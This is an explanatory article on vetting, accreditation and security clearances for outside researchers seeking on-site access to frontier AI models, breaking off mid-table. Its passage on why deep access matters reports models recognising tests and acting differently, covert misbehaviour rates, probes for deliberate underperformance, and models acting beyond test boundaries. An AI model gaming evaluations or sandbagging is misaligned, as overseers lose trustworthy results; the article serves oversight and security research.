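# Vetting, clearance and accreditation of researchers for on-site access to frontier AI models

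## On-site model access and the checks that precede it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that build them, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, keep the strongest on their own servers, where customers can send questions and read answers but cannot look inside. Some safety research needs closer access, and one proposed way to allow it is on-site access, in which outside researchers travel to a guarded facility, called a secure site, to study a model that nobody may take out. Deciding whom to admit involves vetting, which means checks on a person before or during access and has long been used in nuclear and intelligence work. There is no publicly documented general scheme for admitting outside researchers to such sites for frontier models. There are proposals, a few technical pilots and each company's own arrangements.

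### Weights and the three depths of access

A secure site mainly protects the model's weights, the numbers that the model learns in training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how to prevent their theft and explained why they matter more than any other part of the model. The weights are the product of the data, the methods and the computing time used in training. Reports put the cost of the computing time at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids these expenses. He needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and the computing power to run it, which RAND estimated at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The company cannot monitor how he uses the copy or cut off his access.

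A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so copying them takes time and equipment that guards can watch for. But the model's architecture is a secret small enough to leave, in RAND's phrase, "in the mind of an engineer". A search at the door can't detect that, so the site's operators must rely on the person they admitted.

How much a researcher can see and do varies widely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options into three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it.

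- **AL1, black-box access.** Researchers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with a version that lacks the usual training to refuse. They can measure, for example, how much help the model would give to someone planning a cyberattack.
- **AL2, grey-box access.** Researchers also see some internal signals, such as the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and can train the model further on data of their own (fine-tuning). With that they can bring out a dangerous skill that ordinary prompting missed.
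- **AL3, white-box access.** Researchers see the model's activations, the internal values that it computes while it processes an input, and can trace how changes inside it would alter the output. They also get the developer's full internal test reports and details of the training data. They can build a probe, a small program that reads activations, and look for signs that the model is underperforming on a test on purpose.

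A researcher can have AL3 access without holding the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can send activations to an outside researcher through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers. A visitor who can only request activations poses a smaller theft risk than one who sits at a machine with the weights on it, though both have white-box access.

Third-party evaluators typically get black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. By November, access had widened slightly. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and several partner organisations, reports that many evaluators do receive direct access to weights for certain high-stakes tests, but that copies of frontier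 weights tend to go only to people with deep ties to the developer, such as evaluators who work as its employees. So far, employment seems to have served much of the purpose that a vetting scheme would serve for outsiders.

### Why some work needs the deepest access, and why a guarded site

The strongest case for looking inside a model is that ordinary tests can misrepresent its behaviour. Recent models sometimes write, in the reasoning before an answer, that the situation looks like a test, and they can behave differently when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI on the company's o3 model. Deleting such remarks from the model's reasoning raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting them lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Researchers cannot edit a model's reasoning this way through an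 ordinary black-box connection. Reading the reasoning can also miss signs that a model recognises a test. When Anthropic's staff examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview, they found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for recognition in the written text.

Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers, so it is arguing for its own access, and the Mythos Preview figures came from the developer's own staff. Those figures show that internal access reveals something, but they don't show that outsiders must have it. The argument for giving outsiders access is independence, since a government or the public would otherwise have to take the company's word. Others share Apollo's concern about the tests themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 participants from 13 countries contributed,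 describes evaluation awareness as having already confounded some test procedures. It also lists secure infrastructure for third-party scrutiny among the needs that recur in every area of the field.

One reason to bring researchers on site, rather than serve activations to them over a network, is that deep remote access can leak information about the model. Charnock and colleagues note that an outsider with activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) may be able to work out parts of the model, possibly even its weights. Secure enclaves are a partial solution. These chips encrypt whatever they hold in memory, so two parties can combine secret material without showing it to each other or to the computer's owner. Trask and colleagues used one to run private safety questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary Google model, without Google seeing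 the questions or the evaluators seeing the weights.

That pilot ran on a single graphics processor, and models with trillions of parameters need many linked together, which the team names as its next step. The evaluators also could not inspect some of Google's code. More importantly, the pilot tested only black-box access, putting questions to a model and scoring the answers. Both parties must approve all code before it runs, and Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power, are now the bottleneck. A researcher who explores a model's internals, choosing each experiment based on the last, would have to seek approval repeatedly. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* sets out a design that would pass internal signals to evaluators without the raw weights, but the layer that does this has yet to be built and tested.

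Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, from Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, proposed that outside auditors work in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), the kind of room that intelligence agencies use for secret papers. Visitors would hand over their phones and belongings, guards would stand at the entrance, the walls would block sound and radio signals, and staff would regularly search for devices left behind. Inside, the researcher would work freely. The three do not know whether this would reduce productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. Their proposal was motivated by a leak in January 2024, when an employee of a business partner of the French developer Mistral put a model that Mistral had shared with the company on the internet. They acknowledge that the company was not an auditor. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also relies on confinement.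 It would keep the most sensitive models on isolated networks, each inside one building, and work there would include studying model internals.

### What a researcher inside could do

On-site access carries risks even when no disk can leave the room. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce at the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the fullest list of them. It names seven categories of risk and rates how much each type of access contributes to them. The table gives its ratings for three types of access and describes each risk as it applies to a visiting researcher.

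| Risk | What it could mean at a secure site | Querying the model | Reading its internals | Changing its internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Learning the developer's methods well enough to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Planting a hidden behaviour or removing safety controls, so that later users get the altered model | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
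| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Finding ways round the model's safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Leaving sensitive material where others can reach it | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Losing a login to an outsider who then uses it | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Keeping a working login after the project ends | Medium | Not applicable | High |

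The risks of theft, reconstruction and accidental exposure all grow when a researcher moves from asking questions to reading the model's internals. Manipulation becomes a risk when the researcher can change those internals, which Hurel and colleagues rate as the most dangerous type of access overall. Their AL3 includes both reading and changing, so a researcher with full AL3 access poses the risks in both of the last two columns. Safety bypass does not follow this pattern, because a clever prompt can defeat safeguards without internal access. Reconstruction depends more on documents than on the model, and is rated high only where the researcher can see the training data.

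The taskforce treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as an outcome of the other failures. Its ratings are based on three workshops and consultations, which involved 39 experts in all and had support from Google. The three authors describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

Several of these failures can happen without bad intent. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights were on the open internet about a week after the announcement. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure because Meta had chosen the recipients but had put no effective limit on what happened to the files. An honest researcher can also have a password stolen. The taskforce's remedies reflect this. It lists personnel screening among the controls against theft, and the vetting of third parties among those against weaponisation.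 For accidents and lingering accounts, it lists training, data-loss tools and logins that expire automatically.

### RAND's scale of security

People discussing how secure a site must be usually refer to the five security levels that RAND set out in 2024. Each level is defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers most professional hackers looking for an easy target. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

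An insider is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it, willingly or not, so a visiting researcher becomes one on entry. RAND's security levels, which run from SL1 to SL5, address insiders only from SL3, so a facility built to SL1 or SL2 has no planned defence against misuse by visiting researchers. At SL3 and above, RAND asks for more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and for software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy. SL4 adds occasional integrity tests of employees. At SL5 everyone works under supervision, and the protection matches what the United States gives its Top Secret material. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

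The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some held that no model is secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If the first group is right, every visiting researcher takes one of a few places, and deciding whom to admit becomes much harder than screening out obvious threats.

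### Five questions about one applicant

A postdoctoral researcher might ask to spend six weeks at a secure site testing a model for deliberate underperformance. Whoever decides on her request has to settle five separate things that people often group under "vetting".

To confirm a researcher's identity, an official compares her passport with her face and telephones her university. The other checks depend on this one, because an impostor using her name would also be credited with her publications and clean record. RAND lists planting a job candidate among the known ways of stealing model weights. A genuine passport is not evidence of skill or honesty, however.

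Accreditation schemes in other fields try to establish whether the work is competent and legitimate, usually by approving a researcher and a project together. Specialists might find that a researcher's method is sound and that she needs to read activations but has no reason to change the model. Or they might find that she has never handled confidential data, and so is likely to expose it by accident even if her identity and loyalty are confirmed and her idea is good.

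Security clearances and lighter forms of screening look for signs in a researcher's past to predict whether she would betray the trust placed in her. But a researcher with a spotless record and the specialists' approval could, in her fourth week, be offered money by a rival developer for what she has learned, or someone could threaten her family. RAND counts both bribery and extortion among the attacks to expect. Her identity and competence would be unchanged, and the checks made before entry could not have detected an offer or threat that came later.

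One check is whether the law permits the researcher's access. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country. If the rule covers what a foreign researcher would see at an American site, she may need a licence, however honest she is. This check doesn't assess trustworthiness, so an American colleague with a grudge and large debts would pass it.

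*What follows a breach?* A researcher may have signed a confidentiality agreement that her own country's courts would not enforce, in which case she can pass the other four tests and still face little penalty for breaking it. A severe penalty does not establish who she is or whether her work is sound, and it can be imposed only if the breach is detected. Logs may reveal that she copied files, but the site's operators may never find out if she memorises a training method and takes it home.

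## Accreditation of researchers and projects

Accreditation approves a researcher, usually together with her project, and binds her to a set of rules. It differs from a security clearance, which a government grants for access to classified information after investigating a person's past. An applicant for accreditation typically submits a degree certificate, a test result, a signed declaration and a research plan. From these, officials can tell that she knows how to handle confidential material and has agreed to do so, but they learn very little about whether she would keep her word.

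The best-documented schemes were developed for government statistics, because school, tax and census records are useful to researchers but contain private information. None of these schemes covers AI model weights.

### The Five Safes

Britain gives researchers access to government data under a framework called the Five Safes, and only one of the five safeguards concerns the researcher. The middle column of the table follows the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. The right-hand column shows what each safeguard might mean at a secure site for a frontier model.

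| Safeguard | In the British scheme | At a secure site for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe data | Staff remove identifying details before any researcher sees the records | No real counterpart; the nearest is to supply activations only, or a weaker model |
| Safe people | Every researcher has training and accreditation | Training and accreditation, perhaps with deeper checks |
| Safe project | A panel approves each piece of research | A panel judges whether the study needs white-box access |
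| Safe place | Researchers work only inside an accredited secure environment | The guarded building and its isolated machines |
| Safe outputs | Staff check every result and remove anything that could identify someone | Staff check notes and results for training methods or pieces of the weights |

The gap in the first row matters because a dishonest researcher in the British scheme would see only records without names, so a light check on her character carries limited risk. Weights can't be stripped of sensitive content in a similar way, since a model without the parts worth stealing would no longer be the one the researcher came to study.

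Output checks are also harder to transfer to AI models. Statistical staff know roughly what to look for, such as a table cell that describes only two or three people. A reviewer at a secure site would have to judge whether a finding about a model's internals reveals how the developer trained it, and few people outside the company could do that.

### Accredited Researchers in the United Kingdom

The Digital Economy Act 2017 allows British public bodies to share de-identified records with accredited researchers. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) handles their applications. An applicant opens an account on its online hub and asks staff to verify her qualifications. She needs either an undergraduate degree, at lower second class or better, with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience.

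She then takes a free course that covers data security, the Five Safes and the rules for spotting a published figure that would expose an individual. After passing its test, she signs a declaration that she will protect the data, and her name goes on a public register. This takes around three to five weeks, according to *Researcher approvals and training*, a guide for users of a Scottish data service. Accreditation lasts five years, and she must pass the test again to renew it.

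People without the qualifications can apply for provisional status, which lasts three years. A fully accredited colleague from the same organisation must agree to supervise all their projects and accept responsibility if they breach the declaration. That rule could be useful at a secure site, where many applicants would be doctoral students, because it gives a senior researcher a personal stake in their compliance.

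Accreditation alone does not give a researcher access to data, because each project also needs approval. The researcher applies through the secure environment where she plans to work, and its staff send the application to the Research Accreditation Panel, which the Statistics Authority created to oversee the scheme independently. Three panel members, at least one of them independent, consider whether the work is lawful, ethical and in the public interest, whether the researcher will be open about it, and whether the data suit the question. The public body that owns the data must also agree, and may refuse at its discretion.

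In its first five years the panel accredited more than 6,200 researchers, more than 1,300 projects and twelve secure environments, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel*, published in 2025. The average project review took 19 working days in 2021, when every application went through the same process, and 1.75 days by 2025. By then the panel's office was signing off the simpler 55% of projects itself, in an average of 0.63 days, and panel members took an average of 3.1 days to review the rest.

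Those figures cover only the panel's review, which the Authority acknowledges is one part of getting access to data. It now plans to make the secure environments report their turnaround times too. It also counts approvals but not refusals, so the figures don't show how selective the panel is.

The Authority consulted on new criteria until 23 October 2026. The draft in ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026) would accept two years of applied research experience instead of three and would limit access to people physically in the UK, with secure environments expected to detect anyone hiding a foreign location. It lists grounds for withdrawing accreditation, including dishonesty in the application, and gives researchers a right of appeal. Even this fuller draft contains almost nothing about loyalty beyond a request that applicants provide any information they think adds to or detracts from their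 case.

### Special Sworn Status in the United States

American officials vet individual researchers more closely. Outside researchers who want to use confidential federal records work in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, secure rooms mostly on university campuses or in Federal Reserve Banks. They need an approved project and a personal authorisation called Special Sworn Status.

The U.S. Census Bureau reviews the project first. Its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, revised in June 2026, allows up to twelve weeks for the Bureau's own review. At least two subject experts read the proposal, and other staff check policy compliance, disclosure risk and data availability. The applicant must show that public data could not answer the research question and that the work, however good the science, would bring the Bureau at least one of thirteen predefined kinds of benefit.

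A researcher can apply for sworn status only after her project is approved, since she must have a demonstrated need for it. Federal officials then conduct a background investigation, for which she gives fingerprints, completes training, attends an interview, and fills in an online form on her past addresses, foreign travel, jobs and references. The Bureau advises allowing at least three to four months for this, and longer for foreign nationals. Project approval and sworn status together can easily take half a year. A successful applicant swears a lifelong oath of confidentiality, with legal penalties for breaking it.

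Every applicant, American or foreign, must have lived in the United States for 36 of the past 60 months and have an affiliation with an American institution. An American who has just spent four years at Oxford is therefore ineligible. The Bureau gives no reason for the rule, though investigators can presumably check an applicant's history more easily in the United States than abroad. If a researcher goes abroad to work for three months or more, the Bureau suspends her status when she leaves.

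Work in the centres resembles what Palisade Research and Oxford proposed for AI auditors. Researchers have no phones or internet access, and they must get clearance for any finding, even a qualitative one, before discussing it outside. The Bureau tells them to allow six weeks for this. Some projects qualify for remote access, but new researchers have to start inside a centre.

The Bureau's page gives these waiting times but no counts of applications or approvals. In one place it also refers to Special Sworn Status loosely as a "security clearance", although the status gives access to confidential statistics, not classified files. In practice the status falls somewhere between accreditation and clearance. It is probably a closer model for a secure AI site than the British scheme because officials look into the applicant's past, though this takes them months.

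### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

British and American accreditation mostly covers access to government records. The European Union accredits researchers to use data that private companies hold and might prefer not to share, so its system is the nearest legal precedent for frontier AI. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a "vetted researcher" can obtain non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content.

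Each EU member state has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The one in the country where a platform has its EU base, not the platform itself, makes the final decision on which researchers to approve. For many of the biggest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply through their home regulator, which makes a first assessment and sends it to the Irish regulator.

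The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out checks on researchers who apply for access to data. The regulator looks for proof that each applicant belongs to a research organisation, such as an employment contract, and for evidence that they are independent of commercial interests. A signed declaration of independence can be enough. Applicants must disclose who funds the project, how much they give and for how long. They must also explain why the research needs the particular data requested and show that the team can keep the data secure, for instance with a letter of commitment from the university.

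If satisfied, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request", which obliges it to provide the data on stated conditions. These can include a secure environment that the data never leave. The platform may ask for changes, but under the Commission's text, commercial considerations should not automatically justify refusal, only a different means of access. The two sides can go to mediation, which does not bind the regulator.

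The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The British panel approved far more projects, 240 in less than a year, but the British scheme has had longer to settle and the companies there are not resisting. The law firm Matheson was still awaiting the first reasoned request from Ireland when it wrote *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

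*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes the experience of one team that applied on the opening day. The researchers applied through the Dutch regulator, and on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, it found that they had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests or proved that they could meet the security requirements. Two of them had taken part in an earlier pilot that discussed these same procedures. This is a single case, based on the applicants' own account, but it suggests that an independent gatekeeper can be slow and demanding too.

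### How AI companies admit outsiders

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examines the public terms of AI companies' programmes for academics. Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, collected 15 publicly documented routes by which researchers could get access to AI models or computing power as of 19 September 2026. Ten met her criteria, and six of those came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

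| Programme | What a researcher receives | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Credits | One year |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Seats | None stated |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Credits | None stated |
| Claude Team Plan for Scientists | Seats | One year |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Credits | None stated |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Mixed | One year, or about half a year for high-risk use |

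Credits pay for queries and seats provide accounts, so neither gives a researcher access to the model weights. The life-science programme is the closest to accreditation, because Anthropic verifies an organisation before granting specialised access, and the approval expires sooner where the risk is higher.

Lavinda found few hidden conditions that only a university could meet, though she had expected many. Two AI-assisted passes separately coded the ten programmes against the same ten-part scheme, and each found only three such conditions in all. Nine programmes stated who was eligible, and five excluded certain types of institution outright. The programmes' terms were less complete on what happens after admission. Six programmes did not state how long access would last, seven reported no measure of whether anyone used it, and between five and seven did not state who was accountable for its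 use. In eight or nine, the terms left some doubt about whether a researcher could go from award to intended use without further action by her institution.

The ranges reflect differences between the two passes. On the last question, the passes matched on only five of ten programmes, so that finding is weak. It also counts unclear terms together with confirmed obstacles.

The study also follows Lavinda's own award, a workspace with 25 seats at an American university. Staff were supposed to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. She did so, specifying that her team would use only public or unrestricted information, and received an automated ticket. She had no substantive answer 18 days later, or when the paper came out. One case can't show how common this is, and she was a participant in it. But the same problem would affect a secure site. Even after a developer or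 regulator accredits a postdoctoral researcher, she may be unable to start because no one at her university has the authority to sign the agreement.

Companies also verify cybersecurity professionals, because a model trained to refuse hacking requests will often refuse someone who is testing her own employer's network. OpenAI started a pilot programme for such users in February 2026. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes an invitation-only tier for security teams that need more capable or more permissive models. Members must still follow the company's usage policies. In May the company offered approved defenders of critical infrastructure a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In September it planned to limit the strongest cyber features of Astra, the first model it rated "Critical"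 for hacking ability, to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

In April, Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company would limit the model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, and that no AI company had done this with a new model before.

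In these programmes the company mainly judges a customer's job and purpose. That is a reasonable test when the model stays on the company's servers, where staff can monitor customers' activity and close accounts, but it would be a poor test for someone working on site near the weights, who might copy them.

### The government's trusted partners

In June 2026 OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first be available only to a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the Trump administration, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press report. OpenAI agreed to the restriction at the administration's request. It called the arrangement a temporary step towards wider release within weeks, and said that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

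The request followed an executive order that President Trump had signed earlier that month. The order set up a framework, voluntary for developers, for the government to examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials had not finished designing the framework when they approved OpenAI's partners.

This differs from accreditation because the officials were approving customers for a product, whereas the British panel approves named researchers for a described project. The officials were also concerned with what people might do with the model's answers, not whether anyone could study its internals competently. Still, the episode shows that an American developer will let a government choose who sees an unreleased model, at least for a few weeks and under some pressure.

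### LLaMA, or approval without a secure place

The 2023 LLaMA leak is the clearest test so far of approving researchers and then trusting them with model weights. Of the Five Safes, Meta had addressed little beyond safe people. The researchers kept the files on their own machines, so there was no safe setting, and nobody could check what left those machines.

When many people hold copies of the files, even much stricter vetting can leave a substantial risk of a leak. To illustrate, suppose each approved person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, whether through malice, carelessness or a stolen password. With *n* people holding copies, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% for 100 people and 63% for 1,000. If stricter vetting halves each person's risk, the figure for 1,000 people falls only to 39%. If instead the files stay in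 a building whose controls stop 99% of such failures, it falls to about 1%.

The real numbers are unknown, and a determined spy's actions can't be treated as random accidents. The calculation still explains why statistical offices, which never hand over the data, can accredit thousands of people after a short course and a test.

A leak of weights is also permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that once weights are public, anyone can copy them indefinitely and train away their safeguards. Licence terms do little to prevent this. The paper cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's openly released models although the licence prohibited it. The rules a researcher accepts on accreditation are more effective if she would have to return to the site, and to the people who approved her, to continue her work.

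### Who should accredit

Frontier developers generally decide which outsiders may study their models closely. Many researchers and some regulators think developers should not make this decision, and their argument can be set out in four premises.

1. Outside research on frontier models is meant to produce findings that do not depend on the developer's word.
2. The developer stands to gain or lose from those findings.
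3. Whoever controls admission can influence the findings without altering any of them.
4. Someone other than the developer can judge applicants and their projects well enough.

If all four hold, someone else should decide who enters.

Researchers need to be independent when a government or the public will rely on their safety testing, but not when a developer invites them to collaborate on improving a method. An accreditation rule would have to distinguish these two kinds of work, which may look alike because both could involve the same person reading the same activations.

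Few people would dispute the second premise, although developers can also gain from bad news, because a flaw that an outsider finds before release is cheaper to fix than one that customers find later.

The third premise is that a company need not censor anyone if it can select researchers whose questions are comfortable and decline to renew those who embarrassed it. Researchers who expect to apply again may also soften their conclusions without being asked. The evidence for this in frontier AI is mostly circumstantial. Developers give weights mostly to people with close ties to them, which shows dependence but not that anyone's findings suffered. The EU's rules guard against this danger by denying platforms a commercial veto, and they also require that any expert a regulator consults have no ties to the platform or the applicants.

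Most of the disagreement concerns the fourth premise. Developers can reply that they know where their own models are vulnerable and that they would bear the loss if a visitor stole one. An outside body that approves the wrong person loses only its reputation. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards, and a company may feel that it cannot let others decide whom to trust. Outside testing has also gone wrong. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that recent models had acted beyond the boundaries of tests at two external partners.

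That incident is a better argument for accrediting places as well as people than for the developers' case. The problem lay in test configurations and controls, not in a dishonest researcher, and the partners involved were already working with OpenAI's models. The British panel accredits places when it approves secure environments.

OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Yet OpenAI was then limiting its more permissive model to vendors, organisations and researchers it had vetted itself. Somebody has to choose who gets access while it is scarce, and Matin's objection applies to a developer at least as much as to a regulator.

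An independent panel could accredit researchers instead, and existing schemes suggest two ways to set one up. In Britain, the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) sets out terms of reference that give the panel independent oversight of the scheme, but the data owner can still refuse access. A similar panel for frontier AI could certify that a researcher is competent and her project sound, and the developer could still turn her away. The refusal would be visible, since the developer would have to explain why it had rejected someone independent experts had approved. Under the EU's rules, the regulator can compel access, and the company can contest only the means. This removes the veto but requires a statute, and no country has passed one for access to frontier weights.

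A sensible accreditation scheme for AI might let a developer object to an applicant on specific security grounds, such as a job with a competitor, but require the developer to propose safer conditions before refusing access.

Finding panel members would be difficult because people who can judge whether a study needs white-box access have often worked for a developer or depend on one for access. Applicants often have similar ties. Apollo Research, for example, works for developers and might struggle to show the freedom from commercial interests that the EU requires of platform researchers. A strict rule on affiliation would also exclude able people who work outside any institution.

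Vetting can also take longer than the time available to examine a model. The American framework allows a government at most 30 days to examine a model before release, while Special Sworn Status takes at least three to four months and the first DSA applicants waited about 80 working days for an answer. A panel that started vetting researchers afresh for each new model would finish after its release. The British scheme avoids this by accrediting researchers separately from projects. Accreditation takes weeks and lasts five years, and the scheme then approves each project in a day or two. A frontier AI panel could do the same and keep a pool of accredited researchers ready for new models. However, some accreditations could be up to five years old when the researchers arrived on site, and would not reflect changes in their circumstances since.

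## National security clearances

A security clearance lets its holder see classified information. Before granting one, officials assess whether someone could bribe, threaten or persuade the applicant to break the rules they have signed, by looking at the applicant's debts, relatives abroad and past conduct. Accreditation panels mostly do not assess this risk. No government publicly requires a clearance for everyone who can reach a frontier model's weights, but some American proposals tend toward such a requirement, and one US agency is considering clearances for a branch of AI research.

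### How an American gets a clearance

US officials classify information as Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. A clearance, which takes five steps to get, sets the highest level of information its holder may see.

1. A federal agency, or a company that already does classified work, sponsors the applicant by stating that her job requires access to classified information. She cannot apply for herself.
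2. She fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages. It covers ten years of homes and jobs, foreign relatives and contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and some mental health treatment. A deliberate lie on it is a federal crime.
3. Investigators, usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), check her answers. For a Secret clearance they rely mostly on police, credit and government records. For Top Secret they also interview her and people who know her, such as neighbours and former colleagues. Some agencies add a polygraph test.
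4. Officials weigh what the investigators found and decide whether she is eligible, a step called adjudication.
5. She signs a non-disclosure agreement with no end date and receives only what her task requires, under the rule known as need to know. A Top Secret clearance does not open every Top Secret file.

Adjudicators use Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), in force since 2017. It has 13 guidelines: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Each guideline lists conditions that raise a concern and conditions that reduce it. Adjudicators are supposed to judge the whole person, including how serious and how recent an episode was, and to resolve any remaining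 doubt against the applicant.

Suppose the postdoctoral researcher who wants six weeks at a secure site is an American citizen who has $60,000 of student debt, used cannabis at university and has a brother who works for a state-owned company abroad. The debt will hardly count if she pays it on time. The cannabis probably won't either if she has stopped, although federal law still applies even where her state allows it. Her brother is harder to assess, and adjudicators would ask how close the two are, which country he lives in, and whether its government could use him to put pressure on her. She could be loyal and still be refused clearance, because the foreign influence guideline concerns her exposure to pressure as much as her opinions.

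If DCSA denies an applicant a clearance, the applicant receives written reasons and can contest them. In industry cases, the challenge can go before an administrative judge. Applicants have little recourse beyond this. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since rarely examined whether a denial was correct.

Under the old rules, a Top Secret holder was reinvestigated about every five years, which left the same gap between checks as a five-year accreditation. Agencies have largely replaced this with continuous vetting, which uses automated record checks to alert officials to an arrest or a sudden debt. But resolving the alerts takes staff. DCSA's inventory of unresolved alert cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental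 Metrics* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform.

### How long it takes

Official waiting times differ by a factor of four or more, depending on what the agencies count.

| What officials measured | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole process, average for industry applicants, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases across government, late 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
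| Investigation only, fastest 90% of cases, spring 2026 | 40 days | 60 days |

The top row is the relevant one for an AI company and uses DCSA figures reported by the trade site ClearanceJobs. The middle row is from the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*. The 40 and 60 days in the last row exclude adjudication and the sponsor's paperwork. For industry, adjudication now takes longer than investigation, although the council calls investigation the longest phase of vetting. DCSA's average industry case for Top Secret spends 97 days in investigation and 126 in adjudication, and the average for Secret spends 59 and 117.

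Older trends in how long clearances take may be unreliable. The GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, mostly because agencies had not followed the rules for calculating them. Officials told the auditors that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onwards.

Preliminary decisions and AI might shorten the wait. About 80% of federal workers who go through vetting start their jobs on a preliminary decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies supplied data for that estimate. DCSA has begun using AI for small decisions within a background check, which a person then reviews. Industry averages do not yet show a speedup close to the one in the headline *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).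 In September, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance.

For a researcher with no clearance, then, a six-week visit that required Top Secret would follow a wait of about eight months.

### Who may hold one

Only US citizens are eligible for a US security clearance. Dual citizens can qualify, though adjudicators look at how they have used their other passport. The narrow exception for foreign nationals is a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), which a sponsor can request when the person has a rare skill that a particular government contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is readily available.

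A Limited Access Authorization (LAA) does not cover Top Secret information, intelligence information or data on nuclear weapons design. Its holder may see only information that the US government would release to her own country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of her life. A Canadian specialist might meet these conditions for a project at the Secret level, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not, however long she had lived in the United States.

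SL5 sites are protected to a Top Secret standard, so if a government ran one under ordinary clearance rules, no foreign national could work there on a Limited Access Authorization (LAA).

British vetting depends more on where a person has lived than on citizenship, because officials need records to check. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) is a pre-employment check, and the formal clearances are the levels above it.

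| Level | Main checks | Typical use | Usual time resident in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
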